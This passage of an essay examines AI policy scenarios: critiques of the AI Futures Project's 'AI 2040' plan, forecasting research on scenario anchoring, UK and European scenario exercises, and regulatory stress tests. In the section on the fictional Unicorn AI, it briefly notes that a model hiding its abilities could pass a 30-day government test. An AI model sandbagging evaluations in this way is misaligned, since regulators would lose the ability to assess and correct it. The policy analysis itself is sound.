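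Kokotajlo recommends Plan A because he thinks every alternative is worse. Even if governments adopt it, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combined with the 18% chance of adoption, this implies about a 15% chance that the world both follows the plan and survives it.

### "Selective Optimism"

The most detailed criticism comes from Richard Ngo, who worked part-time as a paid consultant to the project. The group asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch, and it did not review his essay, *Selective Optimism*, before it appeared.

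Ngo calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. It shows how the details of a good future could fit together, but readers can't tell what the authors want from what they consider realistic. His main example is the handover to AI in 2040, which could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic good one, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and consent to such a change within a year or two of alignment becoming a science. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal.

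Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied that a supplement identifies which parts are aspirational. Mowshowitz adds that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. But Alexander's account supports Ngo. Alexander says that the AIs begin the intelligence explosion soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", and that if they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. The date in the title was therefore chosen partly to suit the story, and people who read only the title may mistake it for a recommendation.

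Ngo also thinks the plan pays too much attention to China and too little to politics at home. He expects AI to disrupt both the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans already fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the power of those companies' owners, and Chinese leaders care above all about stability. Each government may then want to go slowly for its own reasons. Treating a race as the default could help cause one. A deal imposed from the top without domestic regulation could also become a tool for consolidating power.

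The group first answered that Washington already thinks in terms of a race, so a plan has to start there. Kokotajlo has since moved towards Ngo's view. He told Lawfare that Ngo may be right about the framing, and that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now believes that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to do the same. Domestic rules would make a deal more likely. Rodriguez and Cox also summarise him as arguing that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. One rule he favours would make companies use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

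This change of mind is good evidence that writing scenarios down is useful. The published story had a gap between 2027 and 2029, and within weeks its author said what should have filled it.

Ngo's last objection is that AI has changed the world much less than its test scores suggested it would, and the next decade may be similar. Pethokoukis (2026) gives an economist's version in *Superintelligence soon*. He finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the claims about the technology, and therefore questions the policies it supports. The AI Futures Project admits that its economic model is "relatively scrappy". Slower growth would shrink the dividend without removing the case for a deal. But Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doubts superintelligence altogether should reject the plan.

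### Taking over the companies, or stopping them

The reader who asked why the government never takes over the AI companies made a political argument as well as a legal one. They argued that the candidate with the simplest solution wins an election about AI, and that a takeover is simpler than anything on the scenario's list. They also doubted that a president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, or could make a deal with China while it stayed there.

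Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several companies in a single country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because a government could nationalise them and leave one man in control of all the AIs. Plan A responds by spreading advanced AI across countries. This reasoning explains why a takeover would be bad, but not why a president would decide against one. Spreading the AI also takes years, and the temptation is strongest around 2029, when the leading companies are still American.

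Other critics want Plan S. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead. Soares hopes the attempt would alarm leaders enough to make them stop.

The group replies that a full halt would be unstable and hard to get governments to support. But one of its members wrote in the AI Futures Project's announcement thread on LessWrong that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant there wanted to stop researchers from sharing new algorithms, which is almost the reverse of open research. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, though the group would consider such limits if there were the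 political will for them.

A variant between the two plans would restrict the supply of chips and focus less on algorithms. One commenter thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. It also addresses Davidson's objection, since fewer chips would be available, and the AI Futures Project accepts that it would be easier to enforce than its own plan. However, a hidden stock of chips would matter more, because a secret project using it would have smaller legal projects to overtake.

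### Wanted: competing scenarios

The day after publishing the plan, the AI Futures Project asked others to write their own prescriptive scenarios. It argued that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, which makes the rivals hard to compare and more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Its list of candidates includes an indefinite halt, a version of Plan A that starts with domestic regulation, and arms control treaties for chips. It would also welcome plans that are less desirable than Plan A but easier to carry out.

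Few such scenarios have appeared. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he was pleased to see *Europe 2031*, a scenario clearly inspired by *AI 2027*, although his group disagrees with parts of it. Anthropic's *2028* also argues for policies by describing the future they would produce, but it ends before the hardest decisions. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, plans to have his law students at the University of Texas test their own ideas by writing scenarios.

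The list also includes a "CERN for AI", an international project that would develop frontier AI while regulation kept everyone else well behind. It resembles the multinational development that Turner and Kokotajlo used as their example of an applause light. Whoever writes the scenario will have to answer the questions about votes and vetoes that vague calls for such a project leave open.

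## The risks of relying on one scenario, and how other groups test policy

The AI Futures Project has another reason to want competing scenarios, because a single one can mislead both its author and its readers. Turner and Kokotajlo admit this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, where they list four drawbacks of their method and suggest a remedy for each.

### The four costs

Readers may get stuck on details. A story has to follow one path, and stating probabilities, as in "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI," would make it hard to read, so wild guesses and near-certainties look the same. Readers also can't tell which details the policy depends on. Turner and Kokotajlo would put this information in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, as the group did with *AI 2027*, but that only helps readers who look at them. When Ngo complained that *AI 2040* mixed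 hopes with expectations, Larsen had to refer him to a supplement.

Scenarios also take longer to read than principles, and a policymaker may need an evening to get through one. Turner and Kokotajlo recommend adding a short list of the main ideas for busy readers, though they expect the story to be worth the time because it is more engaging and easier to understand. An official who reads only the list has to trust that the writers tested the ideas properly.

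Writing a scenario can make an author overconfident, because filling in many details may make them feel surer of the plan while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. Turner and Kokotajlo reply that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find the confusion that remains in a scenario. The first point doesn't account for the author's added confidence. If writing a scenario removes a third of an author's confusion but doubles their confidence, they may judge the plan less accurately than before.

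Turner and Kokotajlo think the biggest risk may be anchoring, or relying too heavily on the one future a scenario describes. Even the scenario author's best guess may be unlikely, and a policy designed for it may fail in other futures. Turner and Kokotajlo recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and want to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

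### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Turner and Kokotajlo link anchoring to the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. Someone who has spent months working out how the United States and China reach a deal can picture the signing ceremony more clearly than the many futures in which the talks fail.

But adding a detail to a story can never make the whole story more probable, and usually makes it less so. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. An author estimates this kind of chance each time they ask "what happens next?" The chance that all ten steps happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whether or not the steps are independent. With 20 steps it is 12%.

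The ten-step scenario may still be the best one to write. It is nine times as likely as a version in which one particular step goes wrong and the other nine go as planned, which has about a 4% chance. But there are ten such versions, and together they have a 39% chance, compared with 35% for the original. In the remaining 26% of cases, at least two steps go wrong.

How much this matters depends on how many of the steps the policy needs. If the policy works whenever four particular steps happen, regardless of the other six, it has a 66% chance of working. A critic who shows that one of the other six is unlikely has found a mistake in the scenario but not in the policy, so authors should say which steps are essential.

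Readers, like authors, can overestimate how likely a scenario is. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) describe the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a combination of events is more likely than one of those events alone. They warn that AI scenarios will seem more likely when they are more vivid and detailed. They also cite Nancy Kanwisher's point that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios RAND wrote in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the government to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. Anchoring on a scenario can therefore lead to dangerous policy as well as bad forecasts.

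Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to change as little about the future as possible and to avoid heroic assumptions about technology. One of their examples is that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. But a writer who excludes everything that currently seems far-fetched may exclude the future that most needs a policy. Their advice would have ruled out *AI 2027*, and by 2026 the British government was including an AI take-off among its futures for 2030.

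### What experiments show

Imagining more scenarios can make people overestimate the probability of each one, although consultants who sell scenario exercises claim that it reduces overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006). Tetlock had political experts imagine a range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, they thought every outcome was more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. If those probabilities were scaled down to total 100%, an estimate of 79% would become 50%.

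The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The exercise did most harm to specialists in the subject who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

This is a problem for Turner and Kokotajlo's remedy for anchoring. Tetlock's experts imagined many futures and came to believe too strongly in all of them. A simple precaution is to give a probability to each scenario and to a category for everything else, and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

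In a later experiment, researchers taught people to take that precaution. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Tetlock was a member of the research team. In the first year, 2011–12, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts, or worked in teams.

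Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures and use decision trees. It also taught them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities total more than 100%. The probability course taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

The volunteers then forecast whether certain events would happen, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, if it happens, and 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, if it doesn't.

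Scenario training was better than no training, and probability training was slightly better than scenario training. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
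| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped teams most in the first week, when they had little news to go on. By the last week, teams with scenario training were doing slightly worse than teams with none. By then, working in a team made more difference than either course, improving untrained forecasters' scores from 0.31 to 0.22. Team members could criticise each other's reasoning, which gives some support to Turner and Kokotajlo's hope that reviewers will catch an author's confusions. However, the teams had also received extra training in how to work together.

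Scenario training may have helped here because it warned people against the error that Tetlock's experts made. The experiment can't confirm this, since everyone who learned to imagine futures also heard the warnings.

Even good forecasters can foresee little, as one forecasting question shows. Forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. If a policy scenario had included that stabbing, reviewers would probably have called it contrived.

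Both studies measured forecasts, not the quality of policies. If an author discovers that a pause needs equipment nobody has built, they have learned something useful, even if they greatly overestimate the chance of a pause. The studies matter more when the author claims that the scenario is likely, as the post's test for marginal policies requires.

### Five British futures

GO-Science gives officials five scenarios so that they don't depend on one. When it made its first set in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts, it chose five major uncertainties about AI and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The June 2026 update treats job losses and the adoption of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six.

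AI progress slows by 2030 in two of the updated futures. In "Slow Burn", there is less disruption than people expected, while in "Open Frontier", many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. Progress continues in two others. In "Augmented Growth", workers adapt and find many new roles, but in "Transformation Economy", AI replaces humans in most tasks and the profits largely go overseas. In the last, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

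Turner and Kokotajlo tested retraining programmes against a future in which AI automates all knowledge work. An official using the GO-Science scenarios would probably find retraining worthwhile in Augmented Growth and much less so in the Transformation Economy. Because these scenarios leave out British policy, the official can also see which conditions each version of a programme needs, which a single scenario can't show.

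GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely the futures are. Since the experts chose the original five for variety, a policy that works in four of them doesn't have an 80% chance of working. The futures also stay the same whatever policy is being tested. This is a reasonable simplification for a British retraining scheme, which won't affect how fast American companies improve their models, but a serious limitation for an international agreement meant to prevent Take-Off, because the agreement's purpose is to change which future happens.

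### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used its own five futures to choose between policies. The futures range from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own development. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators rated more than 40 options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also said how confident they were in each option and picked their top ten. CFG kept the 20 options that did well across all five futures.

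One of the 20 policies is to unify the EU's capital markets so that AI companies can raise money more easily. CFG considers this critical if a few firms dominate AI or if the US and China are in an arms race, and valuable but less urgent if progress stalls. CFG's approach compares many policies by the same criteria, whereas scenario scrutiny might show that a liability law would help, but not whether Europe should work on capital markets instead.

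The drawback of seeking robustness is that it favours measures that are fairly useful in every future. Half of CFG's options extend beyond AI, and CFG says it preferred robust, politically feasible measures to ones that suit only particular futures. Suppose one policy is worth 100 in a takeoff and nothing in the other four futures, and another is worth 10 in all five. If the futures are equally likely, the first is worth 20 on average, twice as much as the second, but a search for robustness would choose the second.

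CFG also recommends technology for verifying international agreements, but lists it under "Long-term Positioning", whereas Plan A needs the work to start by about 2027, a deadline that an urgency rating can't show. CFG warns against picking only some of its options, because a "CERN for AI" would need computing power from the special zones that another option creates. Rating options individually doesn't show whether the zones would be ready in time.

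### A year at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* (2026) is the most similar of these exercises to scenario scrutiny. In it, Morgan Plummer, who leads policy design at the advocacy group, follows a fictional company called Unicorn AI through a year under the group's proposed rules.

Unicorn crosses a threshold for computing power and spending, and has 60 days to file a safety framework. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then moves in permanently, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Before Unicorn can use its next model internally, specialists from a national laboratory get 30 days to test it. They get further with it on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own testers did, and their results cross a danger threshold in the company's framework. The chief examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy. The company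 stops using the model while it makes the changes. The dispute lasts a few weeks and never becomes public.

Unlike a broad picture of 2030, the story shows whether officials could carry out the rules. It specifies who sends the letter, how long the company has to answer, and who provides the computing power for the tests. This covers much of what the commenter on the AI Futures Project blog wanted scenarios to spell out about who can act, and when.

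Plummer says the story is an illustration and that none of it is predictive. To pass scenario scrutiny, the story would need to include people who resist the rules, starting with Unicorn's rivals. Thirty days of testing and a few weeks of repairs would use up most of the two-month lead that OpenBrain has over DeepCent in *AI 2027*. As with Weil's insurance rule, the government would be tempted to grant an exemption. In response, the proposal could set the conditions for an exemption in advance or make the tests faster.

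Companies would also look for ways around the rules. One could keep its training runs just below the threshold. Another might raise the danger levels in its own framework as far as the regulator's minimum standards allow. The story does cover false reporting. Unicorn reports every quarter how much of its research is automated by AI, and the examiners file their own estimates, so a false figure would stand out. But if the specialists find nothing in 30 days, Unicorn can go ahead, so a model that hides its abilities has a good chance of passing.

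The regulator also has an emergency power for imminent and severe harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that the regulator will almost never need it, and nobody uses it in the story. A tougher version would have the examiners discover a serious danger while a foreign rival is about to catch up, and show whether the official in charge uses the power.

### The law in hostile hands

The regulators in Plummer's scenario are competent and fair. In the 2024 essay *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute asks what happens when regulators aren't. Testers "red team" an AI system by trying to misuse it to find its weaknesses, and Chilson applies this method to California's SB 1047, which was nearing its final votes when he wrote the essay. Turner and Kokotajlo credit Chilson, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, with earlier work on using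 scenarios to test AI legislation.

In one of his scenarios, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. A small subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built partly on a large developer's AI model. The damage comes to $400 million, and a woman suffers kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails.

An ambitious prosecutor targets the AI developer because it is famous and has the most money. The bill sets a $500 million threshold for a "critical harm" of this kind, but it also covers other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million in harm is close enough. The bill requires only reasonable care, so the prosecutor treats the accident as evidence that the developer didn't take it. The developer may settle even if it expects to win, to avoid the cost of a trial.

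The other scenario has no accident. Officials who want to stop AI development investigate each safety plan as it arrives, ask a court to halt work in the meantime, and issue guidance saying that reasonable care rules out releasing open-source models.

Chilson reverses the post's question by looking for a plausible future in which a policy does harm. His method can expose flaws in a law's wording that would not show up in a story about well-meaning officials. If legislators don't want the prosecutor to win, they can define or delete the phrase "comparable severity". But his scenarios don't show that a bill is bad overall, since a determined official can abuse almost any law. Chilson was also a committed opponent of SB 1047, and he deliberately imagined an extremely aggressive prosecutor. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody will find out how prosecutors would have used it.

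The same approach would improve the Unicorn story. The specialists can have more than 30 days if they ask in writing and give a reason. An official who wanted to stop the company, or to help one of its competitors, could keep finding reasons. The proposal could prevent this by limiting the number of extensions or by letting Unicorn appeal to a court.
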